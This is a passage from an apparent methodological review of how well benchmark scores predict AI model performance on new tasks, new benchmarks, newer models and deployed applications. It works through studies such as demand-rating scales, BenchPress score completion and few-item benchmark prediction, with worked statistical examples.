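An average score gives the same forecast for every item, easy or hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* by rating what each item demands.

Each test item is rated on 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality and volume. A low rating for atypicality means that a model has probably seen something similar in training. Volume is the amount of work in an item. For example, an item that requires ten simple sums to all be right for a single mark is harder than an item with one sum, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

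Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten could answer an item at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and so on. This rule is meant to make level 3 in logic comparable to level 3 in chemistry, but Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated the scales on people.

GPT-4o used the written definitions of the levels to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of 900 ratings, it agreed closely with the consensus of five human raters, although all five co-wrote the article.

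The researchers then estimated the abilities of fifteen language models that had answered all the items. For each model and each scale, they calculated the success rate at every level, counting only items whose other demands were no higher than that level. Failing an easy logic problem that requires advanced chemistry therefore doesn't lower the estimate of a model's logic ability. They fitted a falling curve to the success rates, and the model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which the curve reaches 50%.

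For Llama-3.1-405B, this gave an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, based on 3,785 items on which the model averaged 62%. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, unlike the abilities in the item response and factor models discussed earlier.

The profile of 18 abilities can explain scores that look inconsistent. A small DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It solves 90.5% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions that typically demand levels of 2, 1 and 0 in those abilities. On the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, some demands reach 4 or 5, and the model solves 13.3%. It solves 61.8% of the easy half of OlymMATH but only 59.1% of GPQA, which has lower reasoning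 demands. The GPQA score is lower because those questions also require a good deal of scientific knowledge.

The main item-by-item forecasts don't use the profile. Instead, Zhou and colleagues train a separate classifier for each model. It takes the 19 ratings of an item and learns from the model's past answers which combinations tend to lead to failure. Given the ratings of a new item, it returns a probability of success. The researchers tested it on random items, on whole tasks and on whole benchmarks that they had left out of its training:

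| Left out of training | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Discrimination is the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

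On a new benchmark, the classifier puts a right and a wrong item in the correct order about three times out of four. Using the model's average score would get only half of these pairs right, since it is the same for every item. A stronger baseline was a language model trained to predict success from the question's text. It did as well as the classifier on random items and scored 0.79 on new tasks, so the ratings had only a small advantage there. On new benchmarks, its performance fell considerably more than the classifier's, plausibly because it had learned the phrasing of particular benchmarks, which doesn't help on others.

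Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the decline on new benchmarks. Some combinations of demands never appeared in training, and the collection has few items hard enough to challenge the best models. The shortage of hard items has probably become a bigger problem, because the strongest system they tested was OpenAI's o1 and much stronger systems have appeared since.

The selection of items also limits how far the results apply to professional work. The researchers excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones, and removed about 12% of the remaining items because two grading models did not agree clearly on whether GPT-4o had succeeded. This makes the test cleaner, but competent reviewers often disagree about the kind of changes A writes for the company.

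The article also describes comparing abilities with demands as a causal explanation. The evidence on prediction does not establish this, because the classifier learns from correlations in past answers. Testing the causal claim would require changing one demand of an item while holding the others fixed, then checking whether the success rate changes as the profile implies.

### New to the system or new to everyone

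Researchers use the word "unseen" for quite different tests. For *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. Their method used a model's answers to 16 items to predict its accuracy on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

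The method first fits an item response model to the answers of 55 of the models. Success on each item depends on a general ability and on other abilities that matter more for some items than for others. One of the ten remaining models then answers an item, and the method updates its estimate of that model's abilities. It then picks the next item, choosing the one that should most improve the predictions. After 16 rounds, it uses the estimated abilities to predict success on every item in the other tasks.

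The 112 tasks are new only to the model being tested. The other 55 models have already answered every item, so the method has data on how difficult each one is. A company could use it to decide whether a new model is worth testing in full on familiar benchmarks, but not to predict performance on a task that no model has attempted. Zhou and colleagues' classifier can make predictions for an item that no model has seen, but only after training on thousands of answers from the particular model whose performance it predicts.

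Testing a model on more items improves predictions less when the target is a different task. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, the average prediction error for further items from the same task fell from 5.5 points after 16 items to 3.4 after 128. For other tasks, it fell from under 7 points to under 6. More answers reduce the uncertainty about a model's abilities, but they don't change how closely those abilities are related to success on the new task. The error also varied by task, and scores on SQuAD, a reading test, remained hard to predict.

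The main results leave out models that reason at length before answering. In a small check with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers used eight tasks to predict eight others and saw no significant loss of accuracy. Nearly all the tasks in WILD are short and have clear answers, and Krumdick and colleagues warn that long tasks may need abilities that their items hardly test.

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) combined features of both methods and applied them to mathematics. They divided mathematical skill into 35 fine-grained abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving, and used a language model with expert supervision to record which abilities each question requires. They estimated the abilities of 41 models from one benchmark and used the estimates to predict which questions each model would answer correctly on another. The average discrimination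 ranged from 0.77 to 0.81 across six pairings of three benchmarks.

Those figures are higher than the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues report for new benchmarks, but the task was easier. All three benchmarks are about mathematics, and one of them, MMLU-Pro, took many of its questions from another, MMLU. The baselines were also very weak. The difficulty of a new question is unknown, so the researchers gave every question the same default value. A method with a single ability then has to make the same forecast for every question, which guarantees a score of 0.50. Comparing the 35 abilities with a simple rating of each question's overall difficulty would have been more informative.

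A small comparison in *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) gives a rough idea of what can happen when the format changes as well. The paper tested language models in multi-turn conversations in the European Union's languages and compared its ranking of five models with their rankings on other benchmarks. Of the ten possible pairs of models, eight were in the same order on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Seven were in the same order on GPQA Diamond, six on the academic test Humanity's Last Exam, and five on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web. Two unrelated rankings of five models would agree on eight or more pairs about 12% of the time, so even the LMArena result could be luck.

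### From tests to work

Agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, are a more realistic target. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment, such as chillers and pumps. Teams could follow their scores on a public leaderboard, and the organisers later evaluated the agents on hidden tasks.

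| Track | Teams compared | Rank correlation, public to hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | −0.13 |

On the planning track, the average score fell by 11.3 points, but the rankings stayed mostly the same. Scores on ImageNet also fell while the rankings mostly held, although Patel and colleagues cite it as an example of rankings that changed substantially.

The result for execution comes from 13 teams, too few to justify the attention it has attracted. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, which includes a strong negative relation, no relation and a moderate positive one. Noise would also pull the correlation towards zero. If the teams were close in quality, or if the hidden evaluation had few tasks, the hidden ranking could be largely luck. The result does make a correlation as high as 0.69 look unlikely on that track. Patel and colleagues treat the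 result as only suggestive.

One proposal is that leaderboards should rank systems by predictive validity instead of average score, with three tests of increasing difficulty. The first uses held-back tasks of the same kind. The second uses another type of equipment, so agents ranked on chillers are tested on hydraulic pumps. The third changes details that shouldn't matter, such as renaming "Chiller 6" as "Unit-CHX-06". The tests are sensible, but a correlation between two rankings describes a benchmark and a pool of systems, and it can't be calculated for a single system. The proposed formula for individual systems instead rewards a high average and penalises instability, and nobody has yet fitted its weights.

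The same article cites work by Bandel and colleagues on six agent benchmarks, in which rank correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A buyer who knew that a product ranked highly on an agent benchmark, but not which one, would therefore know rather little about its rank on another.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied another kind of change, in how success is measured. In a study it reported in March 2026, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers sometimes rejecting good human work. The problems and the systems were the same, so the gap came from the measure of success. Besides passing tests, maintainers want code to be readable, fit the project and not break anything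 else.

The solutions came from systems released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the share may be different for current systems. Unlike human contributors, the systems also had no chance to revise their work after comments. But the manager is forecasting how often engineers will keep a change, and that could be far from the test pass rate even if the company's code were just like the benchmark's.

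### When a higher score goes with a worse outcome

A benchmark can also rank systems in the wrong order. In the questionnaire study by Jana Jung and colleagues, models with higher scores for sexism and racism tended to behave with less bias. Choosing the model with the lowest sexism score would therefore have tended to select one of the more biased models.

The reason for this is uncertain. Developers may train models to reject openly sexist statements like those in the questionnaires, and this training may have little effect on subtler choices in other tasks. A reliable reversal would be as useful for prediction as a reliable agreement, since a buyer could prefer higher scores, but the buyer would already need results from the target task to know to do that.

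The relationship between general capability and performance can also reverse. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability with the quality of their forecasts. In their first experiment, models read a report on a simulated strategy game and predicted quantities such as a player's treasury or population at several later turns. More capable models made better forecasts at the shortest horizon (rank correlation 0.67) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42 across 28 models, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.02).

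Many things differ between horizons in a game, so the researchers set up a cleaner comparison. They simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down, and gave the models only numbers from the rising phase. More capable models again made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62. In a second set of series, growth was linear and ended in the same kind of crash. More capable models made better forecasts there, with a correlation of 0.61, so a crash alone was not enough to produce the reversal.

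The models gave a range of possible values. More capable models recognised the exponential growth and allowed for much more of it, so their highest values were far above the outcome when growth stopped, while their lowest values barely changed.

Whether more capable models look better or worse depends on how the forecasts are scored. For a forecast that gives the outcome a probability $F(z)$ of being at most $z$, and an actual outcome $y$, Merrill and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, in which lower is better:

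$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the outcome is 100 cases. One forecaster gives a 90% chance of 100 cases and a 10% chance of 1,000. Another gives the same 90% chance of 100 cases but a 10% chance of 10,000. The first forecaster's penalty covers a distance of 900 cases, for a score of $0.1^2 \times 900 = 9$. The second scores $0.1^2 \times 9{,}900 = 99$.

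Both give a 10% chance of more than 200 cases, so a score based on that question can't separate them. On yes-or-no questions about the strategy game, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.45. The index is therefore a good guide to forecasting in one sense and a bad one in another, and which matters depends on what the forecast is for. An estimate ten times too high would matter a great deal to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare.

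The reversal also appeared in real data on Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation. But Merrill and colleagues chose those episodes because the trend broke, so forecasts of continued growth were bound to do badly. The measles evidence is more convincing because they used every suitable season in US records from 1928 to 1962. Across 1,339 series, the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty. Influenza, whose outbreaks overshoot less, showed no reversal.

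Changing the prompt could even reverse the sign of the correlation. When the prompt identified the numbers as Covid-19 cases in a named country, the correlation went from −0.49 to 0.39. Naming the series made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 separate checks. Evidently, the models could have information about the relevant history without using it in the forecast. An index score comes from other prompts and tasks, so it could hardly have indicated which of these cases would improve when the series was named.

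### Whether covering more domains establishes generality

Developers often respond to worries about new tasks by testing more domains, arguing that a system that does well in law, medicine, coding and forty other subjects will probably do well in the next one. There is some evidence for this. When Krumdick and colleagues spread a fixed number of items over more tasks, predictions for other tasks generally improved. Testing many subjects is a better basis for a general claim than testing one very thoroughly.

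What matters most, though, is how much performance varies between domains. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of a system's true accuracy across domains, $m$ the number of domains tested, $n$ the number of items in each, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single item's score. If the tested domains are a random sample, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mn}$$

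To predict accuracy in one new domain, an analyst has to add another $\tau^2$ to the variance, because accuracy in that domain will differ from the average across domains. The table assumes 400 items per domain, an average score of 75% and a known $\tau$.

| Domains tested | Spread between domains ($\tau$) | 95% range for the overall average | 95% range for one new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 69% to 81% | 54% to 96% |
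| 40 | 10 points | 72% to 78% | 55% to 95% |
| 10 | 2 points | 73% to 77% | 71% to 79% |

Testing four times as many domains halves the uncertainty about the average but hardly improves the forecast for a new domain. Ten domains with similar results are much better evidence of generality than forty with widely differing results. Extra domains still help estimate the spread, which is unknown in practice, but evaluators need to report the spread as well as the average.

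The calculation also assumes that domains are sampled at random, but benchmark designers choose tasks that are quick to run and easy to grade. Zhou and colleagues required an objective right answer, and WILD consists mainly of short tasks with clear answers. Results on WILD's 163 tasks could agree closely with one another and still poorly predict performance on a three-week software project.

Large collections of benchmarks also mix many demands into one average score. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of their 20 benchmarks contains a good range of demand levels for the abilities it is supposed to test, and low levels for everything else. None met both conditions well. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation, but its items vary mainly in how much attention they require to find the relevant information. Combining the 20 benchmarks gives a wider range of levels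 on each scale, but a combined average of, say, 70% doesn't show whether the failures come from logic, chemistry or the length of the questions.

Breaking the average down by subject doesn't solve this. In the supplement to their article, Zhou and colleagues object to popular charts that present a model's percentage in each subject as a capability profile, because each percentage still depends on how hard that subject's items are. They also argue that no fixed benchmark can represent everything people do with a general-purpose model, and that evaluators should infer a model's abilities and compare them with the demands of each new task.

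On this view, an evaluator should cover combinations of demands instead of a list of subjects, because a contract and a medical record may make similar demands, and a system that handles one should then handle the other. But this can't guarantee generality either. Six levels on 18 scales allow about 100 trillion combinations, and the collection has 16,108 items. A predictor doesn't need an example of every combination, since success usually declines smoothly as demands rise and many combinations may never occur. But the scales must include the new task's important demands. The current scales don't cover navigation, for example, and if they had left out logical reasoning before reasoning models appeared, the method would have missed those models' main improvement.

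### What separates the successes from the failures

Studies that changed one thing at a time give the clearest evidence of why projections fail. Merrill and colleagues changed the shape of growth, and the correlation changed sign. When METR kept the same problems and solutions but changed the judge, about half of the successes no longer counted as successes. In the other comparisons, the tasks, format, scoring and exposure often changed together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the failure. Failures also tend to come from comparisons of only a few systems, where chance alone can change the ranking.

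Still, the results suggest that a ranking is likely to carry over if the systems have had similar exposure to the test, if whatever makes the new task harder affects them about equally, and if their scores differ by more than the noise on both tasks. ImageNet meets these conditions, and the planning track seems to come close. To predict the score itself, the evaluator must also know how difficult the new items are, either because other systems have answered them, as in WILD, or because a rating of their demands has predicted performance on similar combinations of demands before. That is why Zhou and colleagues' forecasts were better for new tasks from familiar benchmarks than for new benchmarks.

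Both kinds of prediction also require success to mean the same thing in the source and the target. This is easy to overlook because the same label can be used for different measures. "Solved the problem" can mean passing a test or satisfying a maintainer, and "a good forecast" can mean a well-judged probability for one threshold or a sensible range of values.

The programming benchmark gives some reason to expect A to do better than B on the software company's code, if neither has seen the test problems and both cope about equally well with old, undocumented code. It gives little reason to expect a success rate near 80%. It gives even less reason to believe the manager's forecast that engineers will undo no more than one change in ten, because it didn't measure whether anyone kept the code.

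## From tested systems to other systems

The tasks can also stay the same while the system changes. The software company knows how often its engineers undo A's changes, but a rival developer may release model D, which has scores on only five benchmarks, or A's developer may ship a new version under the same name. The company may also have scores for A alone and want to predict the performance of its own coding assistant, which combines A with the company's prompts, tools and test suite.

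Each case involves predicting results for a different system, but the available evidence differs. An analyst can predict D's missing scores from the scores of other models. For the new version of A, a closely related model has a full set of results. There may be no comparable results for the assistant, because public leaderboards list models run in the developer's harness or the leaderboard's own.

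### How BenchPress fills in missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos designed BenchPress for cases like D's. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly from developers' release materials, and arranged them in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Only 23.3% of the cells contain a score, and BenchPress predicts the rest.

It starts by converting percentages to logits. It then rescales each column by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model on that benchmark. Next, it fits the formula

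$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x}_m + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $\hat{x}_{mb}$ is the predicted value for model $m$ on benchmark $b$, and $\bar{x}_m$ is the model's average over the benchmarks it has taken. Each model also has two numbers of its own, $u_{m1}$ and $u_{m2}$, and so does each benchmark. Their products adjust the prediction for models that do better on some kinds of benchmark than on others. (The full formula includes the overall average and the benchmark's average, but the rescaling has set both to zero.) Finally, BenchPress reverses the conversions to get a percentage.

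Suppose the models tested on a benchmark have a mean score of 0.4 logits (about 60%) and a standard deviation of 1 logit. D typically scores 0.8 standard deviations above average on the benchmarks it has taken. From this alone, its predicted score is 1.2 logits (77%). If the products add 0.2 because D is strong in what this benchmark emphasises, the prediction rises to 1.4 logits (80%).

An algorithm finds the numbers by holding the benchmark numbers fixed while it searches for the model numbers that best reproduce the known scores. It then holds the model numbers fixed and adjusts the benchmark numbers, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large numbers makes it less likely to fit noise. The method is called rank-2 because each model and each benchmark has two numbers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two because that predicted hidden scores best. Two also worked best when they removed the newest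 17 models and predicted each one's hidden scores from older models and two-thirds of its own scores. They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variance in parts of the table with no missing scores, but high percentages are easier to reach in parts this small. One has only six models, so five factors would necessarily explain all of its variance.

### How accurate the predictions are

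When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Using each benchmark's average score as the prediction for every model gave a median error of about 10 points. Some of BenchPress's error comes from the published scores, which can shift by more than five points with a different harness. On a larger table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the error was 4.4 points.

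BenchPress put two models in the right order on a benchmark 92.1% of the time when their true scores differed by at least five points, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs that weren't tied. Picking out the best models was harder. The predicted top tenth on a benchmark typically contained 72% of the models that belonged there.

In these tests, BenchPress could use scores from models released after the one it was predicting. For a more realistic test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of each of 27 models released in 2025 using only earlier models' scores and a few of that model's own scores, chosen at random. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

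These figures somewhat understate the error because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and BenchPress sees ten of them, the median is the 13th smallest of 25 errors. Ten of those are automatically zero, so the median is only the third smallest of the 15 errors on scores BenchPress had to predict. With five known scores, it is the eighth smallest of 20, which is much closer to the middle. The figure of 4.83 is therefore a reasonable but slightly optimistic guide to D's case, while 2.57 is not a reasonable guide.

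For comparison, Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt named the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it did not. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had other useful information about the models, or because it had memorized their published scores, which would not help it predict the scores of a new model.

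### When BenchPress fails

The typical error was about forty times larger for the least predictable model than for the most predictable one. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the table and ran the predictions again. Accuracy fell when they removed models whose scores closely tracked the target model's, or hid more of the target's own scores. They predicted the newest third of the models more accurately from the middle third than from the oldest third. Benchmarks were harder to predict if few models had taken them, if their scores varied widely, or if no other benchmark ranked models similarly. Surprisingly, removing every other benchmark in the same category made no detectable difference.

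The company should therefore distrust a prediction for D if D is unlike the models in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress is unreliable for a model without a close neighbour. For a model stronger than every model in the table, they recommend extrapolating from weaker models instead. They have not tested BenchPress on specialised areas such as speech and robotics.

They also trained a small model to flag risky predictions, using the disagreement between several prediction methods and the amount of supporting data. Among the fifth of predictions that it rated safest, the median error was only 1.8 points. A company could accept those predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest. But the small model learned from prediction errors on existing models, and predictions for a new kind of model may fail in different ways.

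### Predicting from a few items

Sometimes the company can afford to run D on only part of the benchmark it cares about and has to predict D's full score. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this task from BenchPress's, in which the model has answered none of the target benchmark's questions. It treats both as cases of the general problem of predicting scores from an incomplete collection of models' answers.

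Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method estimated a target model's full benchmark score from its answers to 50 items and the complete results of a set of source models. In one version of the test, source and target models came from a random split of the same pool. In the other, the source models were the weaker half of the pool and the targets were the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

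| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response model with weighted items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, every other method in the table beat the plain average. For stronger models, regression and low-rank completion were about three times worse than the plain average, and more data helped these two methods little. With 200 items, the plain average was off by 2.0 points and regression by 11.1.

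Regression can go wrong when a model is much stronger than the source models. As a simplified example, suppose the source models' true scores average 50% with a standard deviation of seven points, and the standard error of a 50-item sample is about the same. The best linear forecast is then halfway between 50% and the sample score, because half the variance in sample scores is noise. This reduces the typical error from seven points to five. But if a much stronger model gets 90% of the sample right, its forecast is only 70%. More items would reduce the noise, but the analyst still wouldn't know how to apply a rule fitted to weak models to a strong one.

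The exception is a method called augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. It uses the source models' results to predict how the target will do on each item, but only to correct for an unrepresentative sample. If the target has answered $n$ of $N$ items, the estimate is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{tested}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar{p}_{\text{untested}} - \bar{p}_{\text{tested}}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{tested}}$ is the target's actual average on the tested items and each $\bar{p}$ is an average prediction. Say a model gets 60% on 50 of 1,000 items, and the predictions average 55% for those items and 59% for the rest. The tested items were apparently a little hard, so the estimate goes up to 60 + 0.95 × 4, or 63.8%. Poor predictions make the correction less useful, but they don't pull the estimate towards the scores of weaker models.

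AIPW beat the plain average for stronger models on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though the gains were modest. Doubling the sample to 100 items and taking a plain average reduced the error further, to 3.1 points.

Later work has improved the choice of items and the regression. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) chooses items that are informative about the total score but don't duplicate one another, then predicts the total with a more flexible regression. This generally beats earlier methods when results from about 30 source models are available. But the prediction still comes from a regression fitted to the source models. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, that approach failed for stronger models, so the gains may not carry over to a model much stronger than the sources.

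Zhang and colleagues also measured similarity directly. For two models, let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Their similarity is

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that each score 80% would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of items by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Accuracy alone does not show how similar two models are, since models with the same score can fail on different questions. On most benchmarks, regression made larger errors for models that were less similar to the source models.

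### How far the two results conflict

BenchPress had an error of 4.83 points for new releases, while low-rank completion, the same kind of method, was off by 14.9 points for stronger models in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The tests were very different. BenchPress could use every model in its table released before the target, so a new model was often only slightly ahead of one already in the table. Zhang and colleagues left a gap between the weaker half of their models and the top 30%, which they predicted. BenchPress's inputs were also more stable, because a benchmark score usually averages over many items, whereas each input in the other study was one right or wrong answer.

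The studies agree on the main point, that predictions need close peers and recent models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite the earlier study as having reached the same conclusion. If anything, the warning applies more strongly to predictions across benchmarks. Someone who has 50 of D's answers can always fall back on their average, which works for any model, however unusual. They can't do this if D has answered none of the benchmark's questions.

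Helm and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on the same data. On a collection of 18 tasks and 93 models, low-rank completion from other tasks had an average error of 10.5 points, while scoring eight of the model's answers on the target task had an error of 9.2. On a second collection, the errors were 9.6 and 8.1 points. Their own method, which compares the text of models' answers to similar questions, had an error of 7.0 points on the second collection without any answers from the target task, and 5.0 when they combined eight answers with other predictions. The comparison is rough because the methods used different amounts of data, but if the company can run even a few items from the benchmark it cares about, it probably should.

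### Correlations across years and among contemporaries

Much of the apparent predictability of benchmark scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of two components. One is shared by both benchmarks and rises from one model generation to the next. The other is separate for each benchmark and has a standard deviation of five points. The table shows how well one score predicts the other in two pools of models.

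| Pool | Spread of shared component | Correlation | Typical error without the other score | Typical error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several years of models | 20 points | 0.94 | 20.6 points | 7.0 points |
| One season's releases | 3 points | 0.26 | 5.8 points | 5.6 points |

Both rows use the same benchmarks. In the wide pool, knowing a system's score on one benchmark removes two-thirds of the error in predicting its score on the other. But for a company choosing among this season's releases, knowing one score barely helps predict the other.

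Epoch AI's warning about its own correlations, mentioned in the first section, concerns this effect. Its example is METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete and has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so rankings on other benchmarks can differ more from its ranking. Epoch AI says the effect helps explain why some benchmarks correlate highly with others even though current models differ on them.

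The same caution applies to BenchPress's 92.1% accuracy in ordering pairs of models. Its table includes models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, released more than two years apart. Many pairs that differ by five points will be easy to order because the models come from different generations. Accuracy could be well below 92% for pairs released in the same month.

Comparing two benchmarks on only a few models can also inflate their correlation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, which imitates professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search, but only five models had scores on both. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will have a correlation stronger than 0.96, positive or negative, about one time in a hundred. An analyst who searches a hundred benchmarks for the best match can easily find one that strong by chance.

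Differences between models from the same period may also reflect how developers prepared them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) observe in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that benchmarks often rank models in contradictory ways, even when they are designed to test similar skills. The rankings agreed more when every model first received the same training for each benchmark. But buyers usually get a model as released, so the contradictory rankings may be the relevant ones for them.

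### Dependence within a lineage

A lineage is a family of models that share training data, weights or design, so their results are not independent. Of BenchPress's 84 models, 20 are from OpenAI, and many of the models in the table are successive versions of one another. If $n$ models come in families of $k$, and prediction errors within a family have a correlation of $r$, their average error is about as informative as one from

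$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent models. With 84 models in families of six and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 24.

Results for related models are useful when the target system also belongs to a tested family. For example, the results for A are probably the best available evidence about A's next version. But a predictor's accuracy on models related to those in its training data may overstate its accuracy on a model from a new family. Holding out whole families for testing, as Gevers and Daelemans did for commonsense benchmarks, avoids this problem.

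Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a similar test, removing all the other models from the target's developer. The effect narrowly missed their significance threshold of 0.01 on one measure of error ($p = 0.011$) and clearly missed it on the other ($p = 0.094$). They conclude that BenchPress relies on similar score patterns, not on who made the model. I would put less weight on this result, since a near miss at a strict threshold is weak evidence that there is no effect. The developer is also an imperfect stand-in for lineage. DeepSeek made one of the models in the table by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Removing DeepSeek's other models would leave that model's Llama relatives in the table.

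### From a model to an application

Each row in BenchPress is a model in one standard configuration. An application adds components that can change which model is best. Suppose the Ontario law firm's model answers 90% of questions correctly when it has the right statutes and cases, and 20% when it doesn't. If the search tool finds the right material for 70% of questions, the application answers 69% correctly (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20%) before any lawyer reviews the answers. A rival model gets 85% with the right material and 45% without it, perhaps because it learned more law in training. It would answer 73% correctly in the same application, even though a benchmark that supplies the legal texts would rank it second.

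Small losses can also compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) starts with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, multiplies it by nine factors for changes such as an older model, less reasoning, no tools and a simpler harness, and ends at 9.9%. This result is an illustration, not a measurement. Only three of the factors come from direct comparisons on the benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model. The multiplication also assumes that the factors are independent. Even so, it is risky to treat each difference as minor, because nine changes that each preserve 90% of performance would together preserve only 39%.

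An application can also do better than the bare model, as when a good harness raises the score. Unless the company tests the application, it may not know which of the two does better.

### Conclusions about current AI from older models

Researchers who test one model and draw a conclusion about "AI" are projecting from one system to others, often without saying so. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields, nearly all published between 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model to extract details from the papers, and compared the most capable model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

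On Epoch AI's capability index, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and was growing by about four points a year. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52. Gringras and Salahshoor also assumed that "ChatGPT", without a version, meant GPT-3.5. Choosing the version by date instead lowers the overall median to 9.01. The systems may have been less out of date when researchers tested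 them than the headline figure suggests, but the gap is still wider for someone who reads a paper a year later.

Papers often omit the settings as well. Among papers with an accessible full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 21.2% stated whether the reasoning mode was on. For models that can use tools, 5.6% of papers stated whether tools were available. Without this information, a later researcher can't tell whether a different result comes from the new model or from a different configuration.

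The audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, because they did not rerun any of the studies. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use older models than papers with positive ones, but found no reliable difference. An older model's failure is still weak evidence that current models will fail, since they may have gained the missing ability. An older model's success is usually better evidence that newer models will succeed, although more capable models sometimes do worse, as they did on the long-range forecasts in the previous section.

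### What to retest after an update

When one part of a system changes, an earlier result is still valid if nothing it depended on has changed.

| What changed | What needs new evidence | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or reasoning setting | Scores for the model and results for the whole application | Findings about the test itself, such as which items are faulty |
| The company's prompts or tools | Results for the application | Scores for the bare model |
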